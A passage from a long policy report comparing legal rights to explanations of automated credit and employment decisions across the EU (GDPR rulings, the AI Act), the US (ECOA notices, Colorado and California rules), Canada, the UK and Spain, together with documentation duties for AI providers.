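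The ruling also addresses wrongly recorded data. Suppose again that the applicant earns $75,000 but the bank has recorded $50,000. The CJEU explained that her right to check her data comes from the opening sentence of Article 15(1), which gives access to the data themselves, rather than from the provision on logic. She should therefore request both the data and an explanation of the logic. CK was likewise entitled to see the profile that the agency had sent to the phone company, and to have the agency explain how that profile differed from the favourable result it had shown her.

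### How trade secrets go to a judge or an authority

Both agencies had relied on trade secrets, and Austrian law supported them. It generally denied people access to their data if this would compromise a business or trade secret. The CJEU held that the GDPR rules out such a provision, because a member state cannot decide the outcome in advance when EU law requires the interests to be weighed case by case.

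The judges instead required a controller that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's personal data to give the information to the data protection authority or the court. That body weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the applicant may see. Under recital 63 of the GDPR, the result should not be a refusal to provide any information at all. Staff of the data protection authorities are bound by professional secrecy, so the controller can show them its formula without publishing it.

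Under this procedure, SCHUFA could no longer just tell OQ that its weights were secret. It would have to show them to an authority or judge who could overrule it. In the Vienna case, an authority or judge could also compare CK's score with the other people's scores on the expert's list, even if CK never saw them.

The procedure is slow. OQ waited more than five years from her complaint to the CJEU's ruling, and CK was still waiting for her explanation more than five years after winning in Austria. Part of that time went on legal questions that the two rulings have now answered, so later applicants should not have to wait as long. But in *A Procedural Sedative*, a column on the second ruling, Metikoš (2025) expects controllers to use the balancing exercise to cause delay, since data protection authorities are already overloaded. Few people will pursue a dispute for years over a phone contract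 or a small loan.

### What the applicant still cannot check

Metikoš's more basic objection is that the GDPR gives people "a right to an explanation, not a right to an accurate explanation". The controller chooses what goes into the explanation and has an interest in calming the applicant rather than helping her challenge the decision. For complex models, different methods can produce contradictory explanations of the same result. Because the judges excluded technical material from what a controller must disclose, outsiders have little chance of telling which explanation is right.

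This claim goes slightly too far as a description of the law. A controller has to explain the principles "actually applied", so an untrue explanation does not comply, and the CJEU expected Dun & Bradstreet to account for the discrepancy in CK's case. Metikoš's point about proof is stronger. The Vienna court had asked whether CK must receive enough information to verify the explanation, and the CJEU did not give her a general right to that. She noticed a problem only because Dun & Bradstreet's account plainly contradicted the refusal. If it had sent a plausible letter naming the wrong factor, she would have had no reason to doubt it.

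Other cases have raised similar difficulties. *The Right to an Explanation in Practice* (Metikoš and Ausloos, 2025) examines cases before courts and data protection authorities across the EU. It groups the problems under scope (which decisions trigger the right), content (what the controller has to disclose) and balancing (how to weigh the request against other interests). SCHUFA was a dispute about scope, and Dun & Bradstreet was about content and balancing. Metikoš and Ausloos argue that Article 86 of the AI Act leaves many of the same questions open, and that the GDPR cases can help courts answer them.

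The Dutch data protection authority published draft guidelines on the right to explanation on 21 April 2026. According to Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026), they cover the content, timing and presentation of explanations for fully automated decisions. Digital Policy Alert's *Data Protection Authority closes consultation on guidance addressing the right to explanation* (2026) reports that the draft would require public and private organisations to provide two forms of explanation. The consultation closed on 26 May 2026.

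The European Commission proposed changes to Article 22 in November 2025, as part of a package to simplify EU digital law. The new wording would let a company treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it. This change would make it easier to automate loan decisions but would not alter what a company must explain about them. The package's separate AI law, adopted in July 2026, did not amend the GDPR.

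### Whether Article 86 has any effect yet

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, which include credit scoring and recruitment, the rules now apply from 2 December 2027.

The postponement covers only Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, and Article 86 is in Chapter IX. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that all remaining provisions that legislators had not postponed began to apply on 2 August 2026, the Act's general start date. The right to an explanation under Article 86 therefore formally exists already.

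An applicant who invoked this right today would have difficulty, because Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6(2), which classifies credit scoring as high-risk, is in the postponed Section 1. A bank could argue that no scoring system will be legally high-risk until December 2027. The applicant could answer that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III, and that a bank does not need a technical standard to explain why it refused her.

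Even if she won that argument, she would face the amended Article 111(2). If a high-risk system was already on the market or in use before the new start date, the Act applies to its operators, including deployers, only if the system's design changes significantly from that date on. A bank's current scoring system therefore falls outside Article 86 on either reading, and the article has almost no practical effect before 2 December 2027.

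For some systems the exemption will last much longer. Under recital 39, it covers a type and model of system, not just the individual copy. If a vendor sells the first copy of its scoring software in November 2027, a bank that installs the same software in 2029 is also covered, as long as the design has not changed. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but private lenders have no such final date. Because banks update their models, how long their exemption lasts will depend largely on which updates count as significant, and neither the amended article nor the recital gives a test for this.

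Consumer loan applicants lose little from this because they have been able to use the directive since 20 November 2026. The gap matters more to people outside consumer credit whose cases involve a real human decision, because neither the GDPR right nor the directive reliably covers them. Examples are a mortgage applicant, or a job applicant whom a manager rejected partly because of an AI ranking.

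### South Korea, Brazil and China

Other countries have comparable rights in their data protection laws, again with different triggers. Article 24 of China's Personal Information Protection Law of 2021 lets people demand an explanation when an automated decision has a major effect on their rights and interests. They may also refuse a decision that an organisation makes solely by automated means. The article does not specify what the explanation must contain.

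Article 20 of Brazil's General Data Protection Law of 2018 covers only fully automated decisions, expressly including those that define a person's credit profile. The person can request a review, though the law does not require a human to carry it out. She can also request clear and adequate information about the criteria and procedures, subject to commercial and industrial secrecy. If a company withholds the information as secret, the data protection authority may audit the system for discrimination. As in the EU, a public body can examine what the company claims is secret, but the Brazilian audit is optional and does not determine what information the person receives.

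Since March 2024, Article 37-2 of South Korea's Personal Information Protection Act has given people a general right to request an explanation of fully automated decisions. The country's Credit Information Act is more useful to someone refused a loan. Under Article 36-2, she can ask a credit bureau or lender whether it used an automated evaluation, and can request the result, the main criteria and an outline of the underlying data. She can then submit information in her favour, have wrong data corrected and ask for a new score. The applicant with the misrecorded income could do all of this under one article, whereas in the EU she would have to combine several rights.

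South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, adds a broader principle that people affected by AI should be able to get a clear and meaningful explanation of the main criteria behind a result, as far as is "technically and reasonably possible". That qualification might excuse a company whose model is too complex to explain. A European company could not use that defence under the CJEU's reading of the GDPR.

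## Duties to give reasons for a refusal

Under the European laws, an applicant receives an explanation only if she asks for one. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA), a federal law against discrimination in lending, requires creditors to send an adverse action notice to an applicant they refuse, even if she doesn't ask for one. The notice either gives the reasons or tells her how to get them. Congress added this duty in 1976, decades before the first draft laws on AI.

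The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the main federal regulator of consumer lending. According to the CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022), the notice is meant to discourage discrimination by making lenders explain their decisions, and to help applicants improve their credit or correct a mistake by telling them the reasons.

### What the notice must contain

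Regulation B, which implements ECOA, covers refusals and decisions to close an account, worsen its terms or decline a higher credit limit. The creditor must notify the applicant of its decision within 30 days of receiving a complete application. The reasons it gives must be specific and the principal ones for the decision. A creditor cannot just say that the applicant did not meet its internal standards or fell below its qualifying credit score.

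The CFPB's official commentary on the regulation, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires the stated reasons to "relate to and accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". A creditor may not leave out a principal reason because it looks odd, so if the age of the applicant's car lowered her score, the notice has to include it. If a single fact, such as a past bankruptcy, led to automatic refusal, the notice has to name that fact.

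Many banks combine a score with a loan officer's judgement. The reasons for a refusal must then come from the stage the applicant failed. If she fails the scorecard outright, the reasons must be factors in the scorecard. If she passes the scorecard and the officer turns her down, they must be things the officer reviewed. If her score falls into a grey band and the officer then refuses her, the notice must give reasons from both stages.

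The commentary otherwise requires little. A creditor does not have to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so it may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". It may also choose how many reasons to give, although the CFPB thinks more than four are unlikely to help.

The bank in the running example could therefore comply by giving the applicant just two phrases, "account balance" and "income". It would not have to tell her that her balance was too low, that it had recorded her income as $50,000, or that another $10,000 in savings would have been enough. If the recorded income is wrong, she would have a reason to ask about it but no figure to compare with her payslip. The EU's Court of Justice would probably reject such a short answer under the GDPR.

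A second federal law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, applies when the bank relied on a report from a credit bureau. If the bank used a credit score from that report, it must disclose the score and generally up to four key factors that lowered it. The bank must still send the ECOA notice, because these factors explain the bureau's score and not the bank's decision. Unlike ECOA, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires employers, landlords and insurers to send notices when they act on such reports.

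### Two lawful methods, two different reasons

A creditor that uses a scorecard has to decide which factors were the principal reasons for a refusal. The commentary describes two methods. Both compare the applicant's points for each factor with an average and treat the largest shortfalls as the principal reasons. One method uses the average for applicants whose total was at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other uses the average for all applicants.

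Suppose a lender scores each applicant on income, the age of her oldest account and how heavily she uses her credit cards. The pass mark is 60, and one applicant gets 48.

| | Income | Account age | Card use | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicant's points | 20 | 10 | 18 | 48 |
| Average of applicants who barely pass | 29 | 14 | 18 | 61 |
| Average of all applicants | 24 | 22 | 20 | 66 |
| Her shortfall against those who barely pass | 9 | 4 | 0 | 13 |
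| Her shortfall against all applicants | 4 | 12 | 2 | 18 |

The applicant is furthest behind on income when compared with people who barely pass, but on account age when compared with all applicants. The averages differ because people who barely pass in this example also tend to have fairly new accounts, and make up for them with higher incomes. If the lender gives one reason, it can lawfully write "income" or "account age", depending on the method it uses. If it gives two, both methods produce the same pair, so giving more reasons reduces the problem.

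The choice matters to an applicant who wants to act on the letter. She might raise her income by taking a second job, but she can only wait for her account to age. She also can't learn from either reason how much improvement would be enough. Raising her income points to the average of those who barely pass would give her a total of 57, and she would still fail, while raising her account-age points to the average of all applicants would give her exactly 60, and she would pass. The second change is enough only by coincidence, because the average of all applicants has no fixed relation to the pass mark.

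The method that uses all applicants is also very close to SHAP. On an additive scorecard with independent inputs, its shortfalls are the SHAP values without the minus signs. The other method uses the same arithmetic but a different comparison group. A bank that replaces its scorecard with a machine-learning model and explains the model with SHAP therefore still has to choose whom to compare the applicant with, even if its software makes that choice by default.

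The commentary also accepts any other method whose results are "substantially similar" to those of either one. An examiner can check whether a lender applied its chosen method correctly, but cannot treat one list of reasons as the only correct one. The commentary does not require the lender to tell the applicant which method it used. A rule could close much of this gap by requiring lenders to choose and record a comparison group in advance, so that they could not pick whichever reason was more convenient after a complaint.

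Both methods assume that each factor has its own points. In a complex model the inputs interact, so the lender needs a post-hoc method to estimate each factor's contribution.

### The CFPB's two circulars

The 2022 circular addressed lenders whose models were too complex for them to identify the reasons for a refusal. Under the circular, lenders have the same duty to give reasons whatever technology they use, and not understanding their own model is no defence. They may not use a complex algorithm if it prevents them from giving specific and accurate reasons.

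In a footnote on post-hoc explanations, the CFPB pointed out that these methods only approximate the model, and that creditors "must still be able to validate the accuracy of those approximations". It added that this might be impossible for less interpretable models. Read with the main text, the footnote meant that a lender that could not validate its explanations might have to give up the model. The CFPB did not specify how to validate them or how close an approximation had to be.

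Regulation B comes with sample forms that include a checklist of common reasons for refusing credit. The CFPB's *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2023-03* (2023) says that lenders break the law if they tick the nearest reason on the list when the real one is missing. They must change the form or write in the actual reason.

Two of its examples show how specific the reason has to be. If an algorithm refuses someone because of her profession, "insufficient projected income" is probably not good enough, even if the lender thinks her profession predicts her income. If a lender cuts a customer's credit limit because of where she shops, "purchasing history" is probably too vague, and the lender would likely have to name the type of shop or goods. In a case similar to the second example, the Federal Trade Commission alleged in 2008 that the card company CompuCredit had reduced credit limits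 partly because customers used their cards at places such as pawn shops and night clubs.

The CFPB treated specificity as more important for complex models because they often use data that applicants would not expect. An applicant who is given "income" as the reason can guess that a higher income would have helped, but one who was scored on where she shops is unlikely to guess that this counted against her unless the lender includes it in the notice.

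On 12 May 2025, the CFPB withdrew both circulars along with dozens of other guidance documents. In its Federal Register notice (2025), it said it now wanted to issue guidance only where doing so was necessary and reduced the burden of compliance, and that it was cutting its enforcement to what statutes required. It did not single out the circulars on adverse action notices as legally wrong. It said the withdrawals were not necessarily final, because it was still reviewing the documents.

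The circulars were never binding, and the duty they interpreted remains in the statute and Regulation B. Much of their content also survives in the official commentary, including the rule that reasons must accurately describe the factors the creditor scored. A lender still breaks that rule if it ticks the nearest reason on a checklist when none is accurate. The biggest loss is the footnote on validation, because the commentary does not discuss post-hoc explanation methods. No current CFPB circular tells lenders to test their explanation methods before using them.

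### Colorado's notice after an adverse outcome

ECOA covers only credit. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) will require notices in seven fields: education, employment, housing, financial and lending services, insurance, health care and essential government services. It became law on 14 May 2026 and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

Colorado's new law replaces the state's AI Act of 2024, which never took effect. According to the law firm Davis Polk, legislators dropped mandatory risk-management programmes, impact assessments, detailed consumer disclosures and a duty of reasonable care. The new law therefore does less to make companies examine their systems in advance and relies more on the person affected to notice a problem afterwards.

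The duties apply when an automated system "materially influences" a decision, meaning that its output is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by scoring or ranking people. This threshold is lower than the GDPR's, because it covers a refusal by a loan officer who considers the whole file but gives real weight to the score.

After an adverse outcome, the deployer has 30 days to send the person a plain-language description of the decision and the system's role in it. The deployer must also explain her rights and give her a simple way to find out the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data the system used. If she asks, the deployer must tell her how to obtain her data and correct factual errors. She can request a human review "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained and have the authority to overturn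 the decision, and must look at the underlying evidence rather than simply default to the system's output.

The applicant with the misrecorded income could use these rights to correct the figure and have the bank reconsider. She could not demand that it correct the score itself, because the right to correction excludes scores, predictions and opinions. The bank may also withhold trade secrets if it tells her so. Unlike the GDPR, Colorado's law does not require the bank to show them to an authority first.

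The statute does not expressly require the deployer to give reasons. A letter could describe the refusal, mention that an automated score contributed to it and leave out what lowered the score. Legislators left the details of the notice to the attorney general, who had to set them by rule before the law took effect.

### The dispute over Colorado's rules

The first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), appeared on 11 August 2026 and added the missing duty to give the principal reasons specifically and accurately in a notice. For example, "credit score and length of employment" would be specific enough, but "internal standards" would not. The company would also have to disclose the value of any score it used and identify any inference it made about the person, along with the data behind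 that inference. In one example, a landlord tells a tenant that she must pay a higher deposit because her risk score was 82 out of 100, based on her rental history and credit score.

The draft also stated that a deployer breaks the law if it cannot accurately explain the principal reasons why a system influenced the decision. The CFPB's 2022 circular takes nearly the same position, but the draft would make it a binding rule and extend it to employers and landlords. Neither document specifies how to test whether an explanation is accurate.

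Under the August draft, a lender could meet the Colorado duty with its ECOA notice if the notice arrived within 30 days of the decision and included the extra information about the system, the data and the person's rights. The reasons given to an applicant refused a personal loan would still follow federal law, which lets the lender write "income" without explaining it. Colorado adds more when federal law requires no notice. In the draft's example, a bank sends an overdue card debt to collections because an automated system has inferred that the customer is unlikely to repay. If the bank does not send an ECOA notice, it would have to tell the customer about the inference and the data behind it, such as her location and payment history.

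The attorney general published a revised draft on 6 October and held a public hearing on 26 October. Business groups asked for more time and warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*. The privacy organisation EPIC and two other consumer and children's groups asked for stronger rules.

*Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act* (Crenshaw, 2026) sets out the objections of the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby. The October draft presumes that a system materially influenced a decision if its output concerned the person, the decision-maker reviewed the output, and the outcome was consistent with it. The Chamber argues that this confuses correlation with causation, because the presumption would apply even if a careful loan officer reached a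 decision consistent with the score on independent grounds.

The objection is logically correct, but the presumption only determines who must provide the evidence. A bank can rebut it by showing that the officer independently reviewed substantial information. The applicant cannot prove what the officer was thinking, whereas the bank can keep notes. Without some presumption, a bank could avoid the duty by having an officer read every score and then claiming that each refusal was the officer's own idea. The presumption burdens banks with careful officers, which will need to document the officers' reasoning or send the notice anyway.

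The Chamber also opposes having to name each source of data, including the original source behind a data broker. It considers this unworkable for companies with many suppliers, and would prefer categories such as "public records". Tracing every source could be expensive, but a category would not be much help to someone with a wrong entry in her file, because she needs to know which organisation to contact. One of the Chamber's alternatives, naming only the source that supplied the data directly to the deployer, would at least give her a place to start.

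Its third objection is that people could use disclosed scores to work out how a proprietary model operates. A single score reveals very little, but someone who collected thousands of scores and their inputs could learn much more. Federal law already requires lenders to disclose the credit-bureau scores they use when they refuse credit.

The attorney general must adopt final rules by 1 January 2027, the day the law takes effect, so companies will have little time to adapt to the final wording. Crenshaw reports that the attorney general's office has promised to focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adapt, but the Chamber considers this too vague to plan around.

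A lawsuit could still change the timetable. The AI company xAI challenged the 2024 Act in April 2026, before legislators replaced it. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) warned that the pending case might delay the new law too. In October, Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026), published on a small news site, reported that enforcement was suspended because of the case. The rulemaking went ahead anyway, and in late November lawyers were still telling companies to prepare for 1 January.

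### California's rules for automated decisions

California's rules on automated decision-making technology, which are part of the state's consumer privacy law, start on the same day. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) compares them with Colorado's. California's rules cover only businesses above certain thresholds, such as annual revenue of roughly $28 million, and only systems that substantially replace human decision-making. Colorado's have no size threshold and also cover systems that only assist a person.

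In California, human involvement takes a business's decision outside these rules only if the person knows how to interpret the output, analyses it together with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Clicking to confirm each refusal would not be enough. If an officer properly reviewed each file, however, the business would owe the applicant nothing under these rules, even if the score had strongly influenced the decision.

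California requires more of the explanation before the decision. By the time a business collects the data, it must tell people which categories of information affect the output, how it uses the output, what role a human plays and what happens to people who opt out. The business must let people either opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human who can overturn it, with exceptions that include some hiring and admissions systems.

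After the decision, the person can request the system's purpose, the parameters it applied to her information, its output about her and how the business used that output. This goes further than the two phrases that would satisfy ECOA, because it includes her own result. But she has to ask for it, as in Europe. The rules do not mention a right to correct the data used in the decision, although the underlying privacy law has a general one.

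California's rules may add very little for people refused a bank loan. The state's privacy law exempts personal information covered by the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, a federal financial privacy law, and that includes most of what a bank collects from a loan applicant. Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) notes that Colorado's law applies to various data sets that California's rules exempt. A Californian refused a bank loan will mostly have to rely on her ECOA notice, though she can use the new rules if an automated system rejects her for a job.

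### Canada's sliding scale

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which the Treasury Board issued in 2019, makes the duty to explain a decision depend on how much harm the decision could do. It binds federal departments but not private companies, so it would not help someone refused a loan by a Canadian bank.

Before a department starts using a system, it must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment. The answers place the system on one of four levels. Decisions at level I have brief, reversible effects, and those at level IV have perpetual, irreversible effects.

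In the 2019 version, a department with a level I system only had to explain its common results in general terms, for example on a web page. At level II, it had to explain an individual refusal if the person asked. At levels III and IV, it had to send an explanation with every refusal, and a human had to make the final decision. The Treasury Board's 2023 revision of the directive specified that an explanation should include the system's role, the criteria it applied and the main factors behind the decision.

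Under the scale, departments do not have to write individual letters about trivial decisions, while the people who stand to lose the most receive reasons without having to know that they can ask. The scale's weak point is that the department fills in the questionnaire itself, so an optimistic answer about how easily someone could reverse a decision may reduce what the department later has to explain. The department must publish the completed assessment, so outsiders can at least challenge a level that looks too low.

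## Documentation for deployers, regulators and the public

A bank cannot explain why it refused an applicant unless it knows how its scoring system reached the result. If it bought the system rather than building it, it depends on the provider for that information.

### How the information reaches the applicant

Suppose the bank in the running example rents its scorecard as an online service. It sends the applicant's income and balance, and the service returns a score of 440 and a recommendation to refuse. The bank can tell the applicant which figures it sent, but it doesn't know the pass mark or how many points each input is worth, so it can't tell her which input lowered her score most or how much she would have to save.

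The provider could disclose the points and the pass mark, and the bank could do the arithmetic itself. Or the provider could keep the model secret but let the bank run test cases. The bank would raise her balance by $1,000 at a time and see the score go up by 10 points, until the tenth query, at $14,000, produced an approval. Testing is much harder when the model has a few hundred inputs, and the provider may charge for each query or forbid testing in its contract. The bank also can't vary an input it never sees, such as a record of her unpaid phone bills that a credit agency may add from its own files before it calculates the score.

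Corrections have to go in the other direction. If the bank has misrecorded her income, it can change the figure and request a new score. If the mistake is in the agency's file, the bank can only refer her to the agency, and to do that it must know that the agency used that record.

### What Article 13 requires

Article 13 of the EU's AI Act governs the first step, from provider to deployer. According to the European Commission's *Article 13* page, the provider must design a high-risk system to be transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately, and must supply instructions for use that are "concise, complete, correct and clear". These duties will apply to credit scoring from December 2027. The table lists everything the instructions must contain, with invented examples for loan software.

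| Required item | Example for loan-scoring software |
|---|---|
| Provider's identity and contact details | The software company's name and address |
| Intended purpose | Scoring consumer loans, but not business loans |
| Tested accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and what could affect them | How well the score separates people who repay from people who default, with a warning about recessions |
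| Uses or foreseeable misuses that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights | A warning against using the score to screen tenants |
| The system's ability to provide information that helps explain its output, "where applicable" | A function that returns the points for each input |
| Performance for specific groups, "when appropriate" | Error rates for applicants under 25 |
| Specifications for input data, or other relevant information about the training and test data, "when appropriate" | "Income" means yearly income before tax |
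| Information for interpreting the output, "where applicable" | The pass mark and the default rate at each score |
| Changes planned in advance, if any | A yearly update of the points |
| Human oversight measures, including technical aids to interpretation | A screen showing the loan officer which inputs lowered the score |
| Computing resources, expected lifetime and maintenance | A check of the software every six months |
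| How to collect, store and interpret logs, "where relevant" | How to retrieve the inputs and model version behind an old refusal |

A bank that received all of this could write the applicant's letter, but the items it needs most are conditional. A provider whose software cannot explain a score might argue that the item on explanatory information doesn't apply. The design duty has no such condition, but the meaning of "sufficiently transparent" is open to dispute. A guide for engineers, aai-institute's *Transparency and Provision of Information*, lists explainability techniques as a way to meet both the design duty and the items on explaining and interpreting output, though Article 13 does not require any particular technique.

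The article ties the appropriate degree of transparency to the duties in Section 3 of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems, such as the deployer's duty to organise human oversight. The applicant's right to an explanation is in a different chapter, under Article 86. A provider could therefore argue that it must help the bank use the score properly but need not help the bank explain its decision to the applicant. A bank would be safer if its purchase contract required the provider to supply reasons for each applicant and to let the bank rerun old cases.

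Article 13 also doesn't require the provider to report fidelity, meaning how closely the software's explanations match the model, though the provider must state how accurate the score is. The requirement that the instructions be "correct" might cover a misleading claim about the explanations, but it doesn't give the bank a figure to check.

### What goes to regulators, and what the applicant never sees

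The provider must also write a much longer technical file for the authorities before putting the system on the market. Annex IV of the Act requires the file to describe the system's general logic, the main design choices and assumptions, what the system optimises for, and how much its parameters matter. The file must also explain where the training data came from and how the provider selected and cleaned them. It must cover risk management and the plan for monitoring the system after the sale, and include test reports dated and signed by the responsible staff.

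The provider must keep this file for ten years and give it to national authorities on request. But no outsider has to read it before the software goes on sale, because providers of credit-scoring systems assess their own compliance with the Act.

The public gets a shorter record. Before selling the system, the provider must register it in an EU database, giving the provider's contact details, the system's purpose, a brief description of its data and operating logic, the countries where it is available, and the instructions for use. The applicant could read the same instructions as the bank, but she may not know which entry to open. Private banks, unlike public authorities, don't have to register the high-risk systems they use. Her bank must tell her that it uses a high-risk system, but the Act, unlike Colorado's law, does not expressly require it to identify the product.

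The bank must also assess the effects on fundamental rights before it first uses AI for credit scoring. According to the law firm Taylor Wessing, this assessment covers the intended use and its frequency, the people affected, the specific risks, human oversight, and what the bank will do if something goes wrong, including how it handles complaints. The bank reports the results to the market surveillance authority.

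The Act does not entitle the applicant to see the technical file, the signed test reports or the bank's impact assessment. An authority can read the technical file on her behalf, but that helps her only if the authority asks for it.

### From model cards to general-purpose models

AI researchers proposed standard forms before lawmakers required them. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, 2019) proposed publishing a one- or two-page record with every trained model, under nine headings: model details, intended use, relevant factors, metrics, evaluation data, training data, quantitative analyses, ethical considerations, and caveats and recommendations.

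The card's main innovation was reporting performance by group. Mitchell and colleagues filled one in for a model that detects smiles in photographs. The model's "smiling" labels were wrong much more often for older men than for other groups, which an overall accuracy figure would have hidden. Article 13 now has an item on group performance, and Annex IV uses the word "datasheets", the name of a similar form for datasets. Günther and colleagues, inspired by both forms, apply the format to individual explanations.

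Model cards have become a common way to document general-purpose models, such as large language models, which can perform many tasks. These models add another developer to the chain. The company that sells the bank its scoring software might use a language model to read payslips without knowing much about how the model was trained. Since August 2025, Article 53 of the AI Act has required developers of general-purpose models to prepare three documents. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires a fourth from developers of the most powerful models.

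| Document | Recipient | Main contents | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU technical documentation | The EU's AI Office and national authorities, on request | Architecture, training process and data, test results, energy use | Before the model goes on the market, then kept up to date |
| EU information for downstream providers | Companies that build the model into their own systems | Capabilities, limits, intended tasks, technical requirements for integration | When the model goes on the market, then kept up to date |
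| EU training-data summary | The public | The main sources of training content | When the model goes on the market |
| SB 53 transparency report | The public | Release date, languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions on use | Before or when the developer releases the model |

Open-source models are exempt from the first two documents unless they pose systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable models.

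The EU's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose models combines the first two documents in a Model Documentation Form. For each entry, the form marks whether the information is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream providers. Figures on computing power and energy, for example, go only to the authorities. If a downstream provider needs further information to understand the model or comply with the Act, the developer should normally supply it within 14 days. The code encourages developers to consider publishing parts of the form but doesn't require it.

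SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Developers with yearly revenue above $500 million must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments to the report and publish a framework describing how they manage such risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident, which excludes harms such as an unfair loan refusal.

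All four documents describe a model, but an explanation of a decision also depends on the person being assessed. Two applicants could read identical documentation even though one was refused for too little income and the other for too little savings. The labelling duties in Article 50 of the AI Act provide even less information. They require companies, for example, to make clear when someone is talking to a chatbot and to label deepfakes. An applicant would learn from a label on the bank's chatbot that she was talking to a machine, but not why the bank refused her.

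### A public register in the UK

Governments can also disclose information to everyone a system might affect. The UK government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard in November 2021 and made it mandatory for central departments in 2024. The requirement also covers public bodies that deal directly with the public. Both must publish a record for each algorithmic tool that significantly influences decisions affecting the public or interacts directly with people.

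Each record has two tiers. The first is a short summary for general readers of what the tool does and why the department uses it, with a contact address. The second is for specialists, such as journalists and researchers. It covers:

- who owns the tool and who supplied it;
- what the tool is for and which alternatives the department considered;
- how it fits into the decision, what human reviewers do and how people can appeal;
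- the model, its performance and its data;
- the risks and any impact assessments.

The department publishes the record on the government's website once the tool is in a public pilot or live use, so people may be able to read about a tool before it affects them. The requirement is government policy, not statute. Departments can leave out information they could withhold under freedom of information law, for instance on security grounds.

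Someone who is refused a government grant could use the field on appeals to find out where to appeal. The field on human review might give her grounds for complaint if, for example, the record contains a promise that an official reads every file and nobody read hers.

### Informing workers in Spain

Spain's Royal Decree 723/2026 requires employers to tell each worker individually about algorithms in the workplace. It was published in the official gazette in September 2026 (BOE-A-2026-19200) and took effect on 5 October. *Desde hoy, las empresas tienen que explicar a sus trabajadores cómo funciona* (Andrés, 2026) gives the example of an algorithm that adjusts a worker's workload to demand, which can affect their pay.

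Suppose the loan officer works for a Spanish bank, and software allocates her files and calculates her bonus. The bank must tell her in writing that the software exists. Rijo (2026), in *Spain forces employers to tell staff about workplace algorithms*, reports that it must also explain the software's guidelines, criteria and operating rules if the software feeds into decisions on working conditions, including hours, tasks, pay, promotion, place of work and dismissal. The bank can't just refer her to a law or collective agreement.

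Employers must give new employees the information before they start work and announce any change by the day it takes effect. Existing employees must request the information, and employers then have 30 working days to respond, according to Rijo. The government's press release, Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social's *El Gobierno aprueba blindar el derecho a la información de las condiciones* (2026), mentions "30 days" without specifying working days. The duty generally covers jobs that last more than four weeks. Employers may send the information on paper or electronically but must keep proof that they sent it or that the worker received it.

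A rule in the Boletín Oficial del Estado (2021) requires employers to tell works councils the parameters, rules and instructions behind algorithms that affect working conditions. Diario Sabemos' *Tu jefe ya no necesita conocerte para decidir sobre ti* (2026) describes the new decree as extending this transparency to individual workers.

The final version goes further than the government first planned, requiring an explanation of how a system generally behaves. The March draft, Ministerio de Trabajo y Economía Social's *Real Decreto por el que se transpone la Directiva (UE) 2019/1152* (2026), covered only systems that process personal data. It would have required employers to disclose that a system existed and which conditions it affected, and to explain criteria only for variable pay.

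This addition may be legally vulnerable. Spain's Workers' Statute lets the government set the "terms and deadlines" for informing workers by decree. El Derecho's *Nuevas obligaciones de información laboral* (2026) questions how far this power extends and cites the clause on algorithms as the clearest example. If a court struck the clause down, works councils would keep their right under the statute, but individual workers could lose theirs.

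Even if the clause survives, it covers general rules, not particular results. The officer might learn that her bonus depends on how many files she closes and how many customers complain. That would let her work out why her bonus fell by €200 in November if the formula is simple, but not if the software uses a complex model. The decree also does not help people whom hiring software rejects, because they never become employees, so they have to rely on data protection law. Rijo reports that Spain's data protection agency has told one company to check the risks of its AI screening tool and set up genuine human review before switching it on.

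### What a form cannot secure

Whoever fills in a form can leave out bad news or get the facts wrong. A software company might state that its score is 90% accurate without mentioning that it tested the score on customers from before a recession. The bank can't detect this from the instructions, but a regulator could by comparing the claim with the test reports in the technical file and then testing the software on recent loans.

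Some rules discourage false entries. Annex IV requires test reports to be signed by the people responsible for them. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and large developers face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. But somebody still has to compare the document with the system to detect a false entry, and most of these forms are not independently checked before publication.

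People may also not read a document, even if it is accurate. Spanish employers must keep proof that they informed their workers, but this doesn't show that the workers understood the rules. The AI Act requires deployers to follow the provider's instructions, which is more useful for an inspector to check. For example, if the provider warns in the instructions that a credit score is unreliable for people with less than a year of account history, the inspector can pull the files of 50 such applicants and see whether a loan officer reviewed them or the bank just followed the score.

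## Technical standards for explainability

The EU expects technical standards to specify how transparent high-risk software must be under Article 13 of the AI Act. Engineers, company staff, officials and some consumer and union representatives write these standards in committees, mostly outside government.

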